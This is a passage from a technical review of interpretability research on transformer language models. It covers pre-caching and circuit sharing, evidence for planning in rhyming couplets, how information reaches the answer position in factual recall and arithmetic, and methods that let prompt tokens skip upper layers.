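Wu and colleagues then looked at larger models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, in the Pythia family. From 70 million upward, the gap grew with size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible in the largest. However, they started from the public versions, which had already had ordinary training, and continued with either ordinary or myopic training on 10 million short sequences. The gap therefore partly measures how much damage myopic training does to an existing model. They also used batches of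 64 sequences for the largest model and 512 for the 70-million model, so the largest went through eight times as many updates, which may explain some of the growth.

The need for pre-caching also depends on the task. Wu and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. On products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number, the model reached 99% accuracy with ordinary training and 26% with myopic training. They also tested padding numbers of up to five digits with zeros. Padding to ten places instead of five improved the ordinary model, which reached 99% accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers. The myopic model's accuracy on those products fell from 39% to 5%. Padding zeros are trivial to predict, so the ordinary model could use those positions to work on the answer, but myopic training did not reward this. Longer inputs also made it harder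 to attend to the right digits, which Wu and colleagues think contributed to the myopic model's drop.

### Circuit sharing

A feature can also appear at a position where it helps neither the current prediction nor a later one. Because all positions use the same weights, training that improves a computation at one position can cause the model to carry it out at others too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

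They pick one hidden state, h(ℓ,t), and divide the whole gradient according to whether it passes through that state. Let G_j be the gradient of the loss at position j, and G*_j the same gradient when the calculation treats h(ℓ,t) as a constant. Then

direct = G_t − G*_t

pre-cached = Σ_{j>t} (G_j − G*_j)

shared = Σ_j G*_j

The direct and pre-cached parts of the gradient both pass through h(ℓ,t). The direct part comes from the prediction at position t, and the pre-cached part comes from later predictions. The shared part doesn't pass through h(ℓ,t) and affects it only because every position uses the same weights. The starred terms cancel, so the three parts add up to the full gradient.

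In our example, the direct part trains the state at "Italy" to predict "is", and the pre-cached part trains it to help predict "Rome" later. But in other texts, such as "They flew to Italy's capital,", the name of the capital is useful immediately. If the model learns from such sentences to retrieve "Rome", it may also do so at "Italy" in our sentence, whether or not a later position uses it.

A myopic model still uses the same weights at every position, so it can compute features at one position that are useful only for predictions at others. Some of what Wu and colleagues attribute to breadcrumbs may therefore come from this circuit sharing.

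Rofin and colleagues tested the two effects separately on small tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In Majority, a sequence starts with ten random tokens, and the next ten are copies of whichever token was most frequent (chosen at random among ties). In Conditioned Majority, the model must instead find which token most often came right after "A". Because the first ten tokens are random, nothing the model computes can help it predict them.

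They used myopic training to remove pre-caching. They also gave the model one set of weights for the first ten tokens and another for the rest, to limit circuit sharing. All versions reached 96% to 100% accuracy on Majority. On Conditioned Majority, ordinary models reached 99% with shared weights and 100% with separate ones, but myopic models reached only 76% with either.

Majority requires only one attention step, in which a head at the output position averages over the tokens to find the most common one. Conditioned Majority requires two steps. First, each position records whether the token before it was "A", and then the output position attends to the positions that follow an "A". This record is not useful at the position where the model computes it, so only the pre-cached gradient can train the model specifically to compute it. Probes still found useless features in many of the models,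 but found them least reliably when the researchers had removed both pre-caching and sharing.

### A board game and children's stories

Rofin and colleagues next trained a six-layer model on random games of Othello, written as lists of moves. Earlier studies had found that such models represent disc positions, but not always reliably. Rofin and colleagues count a square as useful for the next move if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves.

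To find out which part of the gradient had produced each feature, they trained the model once and fitted probes to its final states. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data order, and measured at every step how far each part moved the feature toward its final value. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the totals:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
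|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, as expected, while the pre-cached and shared parts are positive. The model therefore learns about discs that don't affect the next move, but the overall signal is weaker, and probes recover those discs less accurately. The shared interval lies mostly above the pre-cached one, so sharing weights seems to account for more of this knowledge than preparing for later moves. The results come from a single training run, measured on 16 central squares, and varied a lot between stages of the game.

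Rofin and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic four-layer models on simple children's stories. The ordinary model had a loss of 2.53 and the myopic model 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found in a much larger model, so model size alone doesn't determine the gap. The two studies used different texts, and Rofin and colleagues trained for only 1,000 steps. They also cut the gradients at a different point, after the model has computed keys and values (the vectors that attention compares and copies) for earlier tokens. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' setup, the matrices that produce those vectors therefore get no training from their use by later tokens. This harsher restriction could explain part of the difference between the two gaps.

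Myopic training hardly affected the features for parts of speech and grammatical relations, which depended mostly on the direct gradient. But for a feature that tracked a token's position in the original story, the pre-cached influence was larger than the direct influence in the middle layers.

### Useful later does not mean predicting later words

Retraining a large model twice is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues examined only the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features out of many thousands. They switched off one feature at a time, at the token where it was most active, and measured the KL divergence d_j between the original and the changed prediction at each position j. The ratio

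Q = Σ_{j>t} d_j / d_t

is high if the feature at position t matters mostly for later predictions and low if it matters mostly for the next token. Among 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were over-represented at both ends. The highest value belonged to a feature for programming terms, particularly in class and method definitions, while features for articles such as "An" were among the lowest.

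Pre-cached features, which have high Q, contributed less than direct features to making future tokens decodable. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and measured how closely each feature lined up with the directions the maps used. This alignment correlated negatively with Q at every distance, which they consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

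It is strong evidence against using look-ahead to measure pre-caching, but weaker evidence that pre-caching is unimportant. A feature that records that a class definition is still open can affect every line that follows without indicating which word comes three tokens later, so it would add little to a linear map trained to predict that word. Q also describes only the finished model, so it can't be used to determine which gradients produced a feature during training.

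### What counts as planning

Planning is a stronger claim than either pre-caching or look-ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for it. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). In their example, a model given "The capital of Texas is" already represents "Austin" at "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from answering "Austin", the first condition holds. The second probably doesn't, because the model would write "is" whether or not it knew the capital. The same applies to "Rome" at "Italy".

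In one experiment, Qwen-3 models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct article is "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. At "is", it had features for "accountant", and switching such features off made "an" less likely. When the models failed, multiplying the features by five made the correct article much more likely.

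This meets both conditions for planning, but it is not pre-caching. Representing "accountant" at the token "is" helps the model predict the next token, "an", so the direct gradient alone could have produced the feature. A model can also pre-cache without planning. In the sine task, the model stores a value for later without writing anything to lead up to it.

### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by its developer, Anthropic, provides the best-known evidence for planning over a longer distance. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model chose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

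Instead they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and added one for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the newline. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words in between, so that the line led naturally to "habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. These results satisfy both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

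The newline is the last token of the prompt when the model starts to write, and an earlier token once it has written "His". A single hidden state there has to help predict the first word of the line and also carry a candidate for the last word. It isn't clear which part of the gradient trained the state to carry that candidate. Knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" helps a little to predict how it begins, so the direct gradient could have contributed alongside the pre-cached one.

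Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some features. They describe their examples as success cases and say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neither the model nor the auxiliary network used to find the features is public, so outsiders have had to look for the effect in other models.

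### Attempts to find the plan elsewhere

*What's the plan?* (2026) tests for rhyme planning with steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a hidden state. Steering Gemma 2 9B toward words that rhyme with "light" changed the ending of the second line, and often the words before it. To check whether those earlier words lead up to the ending, the paper removes the first line and the last word, then has a model fill in the last word again. If the new word is in the same rhyme family, the rest of the line must have led to it. Such a result is evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that the plan is at the newline.

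Hanna and Ameisen found less planning when models wrote couplets than when they chose between "a" and "an". The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom chose words far ahead of the rhyme to lead up to it. Ameisen also worked on the Anthropic study, so the weaker result doesn't come from an opponent of its claim.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information probes can extract at the newline with the information the model uses. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes could predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average, much better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

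They then patched in the newline state from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the next line use the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching the rhyme word at the end of the first line was very effective up to about layer 30. After that, its effect dropped sharply and patching the newline worked better. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline did almost nothing at any layer, while patching the rhyme word always worked. These models can attend back to "fright" when they need to rhyme with it, so they don't need a plan at the newline, even though probes can find the rhyme there.

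The patching covered only five pairs of prompts for each model, which explains the wide interval. But Gemma's 63% is far from the near-zero results for the other two models. Llama-3.1-70B is the largest of the three, so size can't be the only thing that determines whether a model uses the newline this way.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the effect in four small open models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the newline strongly affected only the next token. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme at the end did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected "around" and ends with the rhyme the poem already required.

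Jacopin chose features by the words they directly promote, so the search might have missed features that represent a plan in some other way. To rule this out, he also replaced the entire newline state in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference small enough to be chance. The two newline states differed, so they held some information about the rhyme word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

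The same study raises a problem for experiments that locate a plan by steering at one position after another. Even random features had their largest effect at the last token of the prompt, so the position where steering works best may simply be where any intervention has the most influence. This doesn't easily explain the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the effective position was several tokens before the rhyme. Jacopin sees his findings as a limit on how far that result generalises, not a refutation of it.

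So far, there is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B use a plan stored at the newline. The evidence suggests that the other open models in the patching experiments do not. None of these studies tests the much more capable models released since.

Planning may also be unusually easy to detect in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that small models have distinct features for groups of rhyming words, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web, but that a search for similar test cases found no comparable groups for types in code or for ingredients and dishes in cooking. The models may still plan in those domains, but a method that depends on finding such features can't detect it.

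## How information moves from earlier positions to the answer position

Information computed at "Italy" can affect the answer only if attention heads move it to the answer position, "is". Early research on factual recall suggested that much of the computation happens at the earlier positions, before this transfer. More recent experiments on arithmetic indicate that nearly all of the computation happens at the last position, and researchers have not yet reconciled the two results.

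### Causal tracing and factual recall

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing. They first ran the model normally on a prompt and saved every hidden state. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject ("Italy" in our example), so it no longer gave the right answer. They repeated the noisy run once for each cell of the grid, restoring that cell's saved state and checking whether "Rome" became likely again.

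The strongest effects appeared at the last token of the subject in lower and middle layers, and at the last position of the prompt in upper layers. The effect at the subject's last token suggested that the model looks up facts about a subject at the end of its name. The effect at the prompt's last position is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer there.

Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divided the process into three steps:

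1. Enrichment. The state at the last token of the subject gathers facts about the subject.
2. Arrival of the relation. The last position takes in what the prompt asks about the subject, such as its capital.
3. Extraction. The last position takes the matching attribute, "Rome", from the enriched state.

The causal mask makes the first step depend on word order. In "Italy's capital is", the state at "Italy" can't reflect the word "capital", which comes later, so the model has to gather facts there before the prompt specifies which one is needed. In "The capital of Italy is", the relation comes first, so the model could already work out "Rome" at "Italy". In Lincroft and colleagues' Eiffel Tower prompt, the lens showed "France" and "Paris" at "Tower", before the prompt had indicated that the answer was a city, as we would expect from enrichment.

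Later work qualifies both the method and the third step. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) cite Zhang and Nanda in noting that noise is hard to calibrate. With too little noise, the model still finds the answer, while too much may damage abilities unrelated to the fact. To study extraction, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, projected each block's output at the last position onto the vocabulary. Among prompts that the models answered correctly, the answer was the top token in some attention block's output in 10% to 29% of cases, and in some feed-forward block's output in 18% to 69%. The feed-forward figure was higher in all six models. Attention may therefore often bring in information that feed-forward blocks at the last position turn into the answer.

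Kulumba and colleagues used causal tracing to find the layers where one position gathers information from several others. They studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model trained to switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase, which takes up nine tokens. They added noise to the phrase, then restored saved hidden states. Restoring all nine positions at any layer brought back nearly all of the preference for French. Restoring only the phrase's last position did little at the lowest layers, but its effect rose steeply between layers 3 and 7. So attention moves information about the phrase to its last token at those layers.

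No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20% to 25%. Once the signal reached the last position, it stayed there until the final layer's feed-forward block turned it into a preference for French words. That block accounted for about 62% of the effect.

It might seem simpler to look at the attention weights and see which tokens the last position attends to. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, provide evidence against this shortcut. They split the scores at position t into one part for each input token k and a remainder for the model's bias terms:

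z(t) = Σ_{k≤t} z(t,k) + b(t)

The split is exact because attention is a weighted sum and because the method replaces the nonlinear function in each feed-forward block with its tangent at the value it receives. The method then subtracts one token's part and measures how much less likely the next word becomes. In a small model, OPT with 125 million parameters, this measure correlated only weakly with the average attention weights. The correlation was highest at the first layer, where each state still represents a single token. At higher layers, the state at "Italy" already includes information from earlier words, so attention to that position also draws on those words. The measure is limited because it keeps the attention weights fixed, while deleting the token would change them.

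### Freezing, scrambling and swapping earlier states

Causal tracing can show that a state matters at a given layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, wanted to know when the earlier states stop mattering. They changed the states at all positions before the current one, without any retraining, and recorded how well the model still performed. They used three manipulations at a chosen layer k:

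- Freezing copies the states after layer k to every later layer: h(ℓ,j) = h(k,j) for all ℓ > k. The last position can still attend to the earlier ones, but they undergo no further processing.
- Noise replaces the states after layer k with random vectors of the same length, and the later layers then run as usual. In one version the vectors are new, and in another the researchers shuffle the numbers in the original ones.
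- Swapping replaces the state at one word with the state at another word from a different prompt, such as "France" for "Italy".

By layer k, the last position has already attended to the intact states of earlier positions at every lower layer. If replacing the earlier states with noise does no harm, the last position no longer needs their content. The last position may still need that content if freezing the states does no harm, but it doesn't need them to be processed further.

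They tested Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, each with 32 layers, on 194 questions about capitals, such as "What is the capital of Italy?". Freezing made no difference after about 15 layers, and noise made no difference after 20 to 25 layers, which is roughly the top 30% of the model. When they applied a manipulation too early, the models answered almost at chance level. As they started the manipulation at later layers, performance improved abruptly over a few layers. This jump occurred anywhere from layer 8 (freezing Llama2-7B) to layer 25 (shuffling Yi-6B).

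The swap gave a similar result. In the lower two-thirds of the model, replacing the state for "Italy" with the state for "France" changed the answer to "Paris". In the top third, the answer stayed "Rome". This is stronger evidence than the noise experiment, because the model could have produced the state for "France" itself. The Colosseum experiment described earlier also fits this pattern, since Lincroft and colleagues patched after layer 20 of 80, early enough for information about the new landmark to reach the last position.

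From these results, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that a model works in two phases. It first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it internally. On other tasks the boundary is less clear:

| Task and model | Freezing is harmless | Noise is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, three models | after about 15 layers | after 20–25 layers |
| One-digit arithmetic, Llemma-7B | after about 16 layers | only in the top 10% |
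| SQuAD, Llama2-7B | after about 20 layers | after 25–27 layers |
| SQuAD, Yi-6B | after about 25 layers | never completely |
| SQuAD, Mistral-7B | only after about 30 layers | never completely |

In SQuAD, the model has to copy an answer out of a paragraph. The answer may be several words long, and the model may have to go back to the paragraph for each of them. A country's capital, by contrast, is a fact the model has learned, so the last position needs only the identity of the country in the question. On a fourth task, summarising 100 news articles, freezing the top 30% did not hurt Llama2-7B and slightly hurt Mistral-7B, while noise made both much worse.

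Arithmetic also differed when the researchers skipped all the attention blocks above a chosen layer, leaving only the feed-forward blocks. On the other three tasks, this had about the same effect as noise. On sums such as "1+2+3=", Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, fell to chance level whichever layer the skipping started from. The researchers suggest that every token in a sum is critical, so the model has to use attention all the way up. But freezing from halfway up did no harm, so even if the upper layers need the earlier numbers, they don't need them processed any further.

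### Arithmetic at the last token

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, give a reason to doubt that explanation. They asked how much communication between positions a model needs to compute a sum without writing out any steps. They worked mainly on Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and represents each number up to 100 as one token. The main task was A+B+C, for example "42+20+15=". They removed connections in three stages.

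In the first stage, they prevented the positions from exchanging information about the particular sum in the lower layers. For each token, they ran the model on many sums that contain the same token in the same place but have different numbers elsewhere. They then replaced the token's state after w layers with the average:

h̃(w,t) = average of h(w,t) over sums with the same token at t

The new state at "20" can therefore reflect the number 20 and its position as the second term of a sum, but it contains no information about 42. The paper calls this method context-aware mean ablation and describes the tokens as waiting. Performance stayed high for w up to 15 and collapsed at w = 16.

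Next, in the layers above, they let each earlier position attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, a special marker, while the last position could still attend to everything. Performance did not drop, so the earlier positions did not need information from one another in those layers.

In the final stage, two layers of attention to the numbers were enough for the last position to produce the answer. In the remaining 15 layers, it could attend only to itself and the first token.

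The sparse network that remains is called the All-for-One subgraph. The paper's text gives its waiting period once as 14 layers and elsewhere as 15, but the graphs support 15. The paper numbers layers from 0, so the tokens wait in layers 0 to 14 and the transfer takes place in layers 15 and 16. The figure of 14 probably comes from the number of the last waiting layer.

They score a subgraph by its faithfulness, the share of prompts it answers correctly among those the full model answers correctly. They found the subgraph using A+B+C in Llama-3-8B and then applied it unchanged to other tasks and to Llama-3.1-8B:

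| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| A+B−C | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| A−B−C | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| A−B+C | 0.312 | 0.967 |
| A+B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| A−B | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| A×B | 0.710 | 0.503 |
| A÷B | 0.887 | 0.779 |

The full Llama-3-8B model gets only 30% of A−B+C sums right, so the low score there may reflect an inconsistent method in the model itself. That explanation doesn't apply to multiplication, where the full model is right 94% of the time. Faithfulness also depends on phrasing. It was 1.000 for "The sum of 42 and 20 is", but at most 0.020 for short word problems about cookies and for lines of Python code, even though the full model answers both almost perfectly. In those prompts, the model has to work out the operation from the surrounding words, which evidently involves connections that the subgraph lacks.

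Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, required more communication. Their best subgraphs began transferring information after 9 layers and did so over 7 or 8 layers, with faithfulness ranging from 0.44 to 0.79.

The lower layers do necessary work at the earlier positions. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of isolating the tokens, such as copying the raw embedding up to layer 15 or letting each token attend only to itself and the first token from the start. All four gave a faithfulness of zero. The last position therefore needs more than the embedding of "20". The lower layers have to process "20" as a number in a sum, at its own position, but the model can combine it with the other numbers later.

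The subgraph suggests another explanation for why skipping attention ruined arithmetic in Llemma-7B. In Llama-3-8B, the last position does not need the other numbers in the top 15 layers, but Mamidanna and colleagues report that removing attention to the first token is devastating. Skipping a whole attention block also removes attention to the first token. Noise overwrites the first token's state along with the others, which might also explain why it did harm for so long on these sums. The two studies used different models, so this remains a guess until someone runs the skipping test with attention to the first token left in place.

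### Two-step questions

The subgraph works without the sum's intermediate result, 62, which the model could compute at "20" before it reaches "15". Biran and colleagues found a different pattern in two-step factual questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono", the model must first identify John Lennon, whom they call the bridge entity.

They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To exclude shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may simply associate the song with her. They then examined the states at "Imagine" and at "is" using Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a second prompt and has the model describe it in words. The second prompt lists short descriptions, such as "Syria: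 Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder, whose state they replace with the copied one. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the copied state contains information about him.

These are the results for three of the six models, on questions they answered correctly. Each cell gives the share of questions where decoding succeeded and the average layer where it first succeeded.

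| Model | Lennon at "Imagine" | Lennon at "is" | Ono at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |

The bridge entity appears first at the earlier position, and the answer appears several layers later at the last position. From this, Biran and colleagues infer that the lower layers resolve the first step at "Imagine", the middle layers carry the result to "is", and the upper layers resolve the second step there.

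The middle column fits this sequence less well. In both Llama 3 models, the answer becomes decodable at "is" slightly earlier on average than the bridge entity does. Decoding often fails, so the two averages come from different sets of questions and don't prove that the order is reversed in any single case. But they also don't show that "John Lennon" has to reach "is" before the model can find "Yoko Ono".

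To test the transfer, the researchers blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They also used two methods to look for the bridge entity at the last position. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. In Llama 3 8B, the transfer occurred around layer 10 on average.

They also examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to the first step (such as "John Lennon") first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in these questions, compared with 8.9 in the ones it got right. If the first step finishes late, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge needed for the second. So they tried back-patching, which inserts a state from a higher layer at a lower layer in the same position so that it goes through the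 layers in between again. At the last position, this corrected 47% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers. Across models and positions, it corrected 32% to 66%.

In those percentages, a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has nearly 500 such pairs, so some successes could be luck. The percentages support the idea that the knowledge is in the model and that depth is one obstacle, but they don't show that a particular second pass would reliably help.

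### Does the task or the method explain the conflict?

Mamidanna and colleagues say their findings contradict this kind of step-by-step processing. The choice of model can't explain the difference, since both studies include Llama 3 8B. The causal mask can't explain it either, because the state at "20" has access to "42+", just as the state at "Imagine" has access to "the performer of".

The tasks differ, however, because a model must identify a person before it can look up their spouse, while addition doesn't require an intermediate result. Attention already computes a weighted sum, so the last position can collect 42, 20 and 15 at once and add them, with little reason to work out 62 first. By the same reasoning, multiplication should be harder because it requires the model to combine numbers in a more complicated way, and the subgraph does perform worse on it.

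The methods also test different things. Patchscopes can show that information about John Lennon is present at "Imagine". The All-for-One experiments test whether a model can still succeed when the earlier positions can't compute an intermediate result. The intact Llama-3-8B might well represent 62 at "20" without needing it. Blocking attention from "is" to "Imagine" stops "is" from reading anything stored there, including the song title, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model had sent "John Lennon" rather than "Imagine".

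Applying each study's method to the other's task would help settle the question. One could try to decode 62 from the state at "20", and average the state at "Imagine" over many prompts with different words before it, which would keep the song title but remove the fact that the question concerns the performer. If the model still answered "Yoko Ono" after this averaging, it would not need to identify Lennon at that position. Neither study included these tests. The two results are compatible so far, and the different structure of the tasks is a plausible reason to expect more computation at earlier positions in two-step recall than in addition.

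### Why a sufficient subgraph may not be what the model uses

Suppose the intact model reaches 77 by two routes. In the first, it computes 62 at "20" and sends it to the last position, which adds 15. In the second, it sends all three numbers to the last position separately. If either route is enough, a researcher can cut either one alone and see no change in the answer. Each experiment would produce a sufficient subgraph, but neither would measure how much the intact model relies on each route.

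Faithfulness can't distinguish between routes that add correctly. It counts only the prompts that the full model answers correctly, so any such route will score near 1, even one the full model seldom uses. Wrong answers would be more informative, since two different routes are unlikely to produce the same mistakes.

Mamidanna and colleagues found evidence that the subgraph overlaps with normal processing. In the full model, they stopped the last position from attending to any earlier token except the first, one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and layer 16 mattered for all but two. Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads between them, and on A+B+C the full model kept 98.8% accuracy without the 59 least important ones. The remaining five were also the most important in the subgraph, and three of them attend mainly to the first, second and third number. So the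 full model also uses these connections to carry the numbers to the last position.

In the same experiment, removing attention in layer 13 hurt the full model's performance on A−B−C. In the subgraph, layer 13 is part of the waiting period, when the last position receives no information about the particular numbers, yet the subgraph scores 0.995 on that task. The full model therefore depends on a connection that the subgraph doesn't need. The subgraph describes one way Llama-3-8B can do these sums, but we can't assume it describes everything the model normally does.

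### Letting prompt tokens skip the upper layers

If the upper layers matter little at earlier positions, a model could save time by not running them there. Before it can answer, a model must process the whole prompt, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long, and most of the computation goes to positions whose predictions nobody uses. Several recent systems skip the upper layers at these positions. Their evaluations test the freezing result on a wider range of tasks and measure the loss in accuracy.

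He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, first measured how important each layer is at the two kinds of position. They multiplied the output of every layer by a gate g, equal to 1 in the normal model, with separate gates for the prompt up to its second-to-last token and for all tokens after that. They then estimated how much the loss would rise if they closed a gate, using the average squared gradient:

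importance = E[(∂loss / ∂g)²]

Importance rose with depth at the last prompt token and the generated tokens, where it was extremely high in the final layers, but fell toward zero at the earlier prompt tokens.

POP therefore freezes the hidden states of all prompt tokens except the last at about two-thirds of the model's depth. The skipped layers still compute keys and values from the frozen states, so later positions can attend to those tokens. Without any training, the average score fell from 70.19 to 68.47 for Llama-3.1-8B over eight benchmarks, and from 63.07 to 62.95 for Gemma-3-12B over twelve. Processing a 2,048-token prompt became about 1.36 times as fast.

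Further tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also accepts images, show how much depends on the details. The scores are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents:

| Version | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81.50 | 65.49 |
| Earlier prompt tokens skip the last third of layers | 80.21 | 63.13 |
| They skip the last half | 78.54 | 34.69 |
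| They skip the first third instead | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| The last prompt token also skips the last third | 77.33 | 11.45 |
| Skipped layers provide no keys and values | 2.05 | 1.18 |

The fifth row directly compares the final position with earlier ones. Letting thousands of earlier prompt tokens skip the upper third of the layers lowers the HotpotQA score by about two points, and letting the last token skip them too lowers it by another 52. The drop on GSM8K is much smaller, perhaps because the model writes out several steps and can recover from a bad first word.

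*Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to work without later positions attending to the prompt in the upper layers, so the last row doesn't establish that this attention is necessary. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B so that prompt tokens stop at a chosen layer and can't be attended to above it. Only the first token and the generated tokens go through all 32 layers.

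When the prompt stopped at layer 24, the model averaged 51.2 across eleven benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for a model with the same fine-tuning and no restriction. Without the exception for the first token, the average was 49.1. Stopping at layer 20 gave 49.9, and stopping at layer 16 gave 45.4. With the layer-24 cutoff, knowledge and coding scores rose slightly, while mathematics fell from 46.6 to 45.3 and instruction-following from 36.1 to 33.9. Oh and colleagues caution that these comparisons of single training runs don't prove that the restricted model is just as good.

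They also tested whether attention is needed in the upper layers at all. When they prevented generated tokens from attending to one another above layer 24, the average fell from 51.2 to 47.2. Each generated token was once the answer position, and later tokens evidently still use what the upper layers computed there. So the internal phase that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz proposed can't consist only of separate processing at each position, at least in answers longer than one token.

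*FastKV* (2025) lets only selected prompt tokens continue to the upper layers. It relies on the observation that the tokens receiving the most attention change quickly from layer to layer up to about layer 15 and much more slowly after that. Discarding tokens before that point may remove some that later layers would have used.

Averages can also hide a serious loss on particular tasks. Johnston and Smith (2026), in *RidgeFill*, compared two ways of skipping layers in Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Both ran the first 13 layers normally for every token and all layers for the most recent 4,096 tokens. For the rest of the prompt, one method froze the states, as POP does. The other predicted the input to each later layer ℓ from the state x at the split, using a matrix and an offset that the researchers had fitted on sample text:

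x̂(ℓ) = A(ℓ) · x + b(ℓ)

On words that the model couldn't copy from earlier in the document, average loss was only 0.019 lower with frozen states than with fitted ones. But when the researchers hid short pieces of information in the skipped part of the prompt and asked for them, the model retrieved 44.0% with frozen states and 93.7% with fitted ones. Most words don't depend on anything so far back, so poor retrieval hardly changes the average loss.

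A fitted map uses only the state at its own position, so it can't add information from other tokens. If it restores most of the retrieval lost to freezing, the earlier positions already contained most of the necessary information after 13 layers, and freezing failed largely because that information wasn't yet in the form the upper layers use. The layer at which freezing becomes harmless may therefore be later than the layer by which earlier positions have gathered what they need. The fitted map's advantage was similarly large in Llama-3.1-8B, at 39.7 points, though it made average loss worse there. In Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces most attention layers with another mechanism, the advantage was only 3.3 points and could have been chance.

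On a larger and newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, Johnston and Smith ran the first 16 of the 64 layers in full for every token, then used fitted states in the remaining layers for somewhat more than half of the prompt. They kept exact states for the recent tokens and for those that the end of the prompt attended to most. Scores on RULER, a set of long-text tests, fell by 1.2 points at 16,000 tokens and 1.4 at 32,000. Both drops are within the margin of error, but the score on one test, which asks for the most common words in a text, fell by 10 to 14 points. The information needed for that test is spread over the whole prompt, so keeping exact states for a small set of tokens is not enough.

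These methods all modify models whose developers trained every layer on every token. According to Johnston and Smith, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers trained the whole model with the shortcut built in. Its upper layers take their keys and values from a projection of a middle layer's state.

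## The first token and attention sinks

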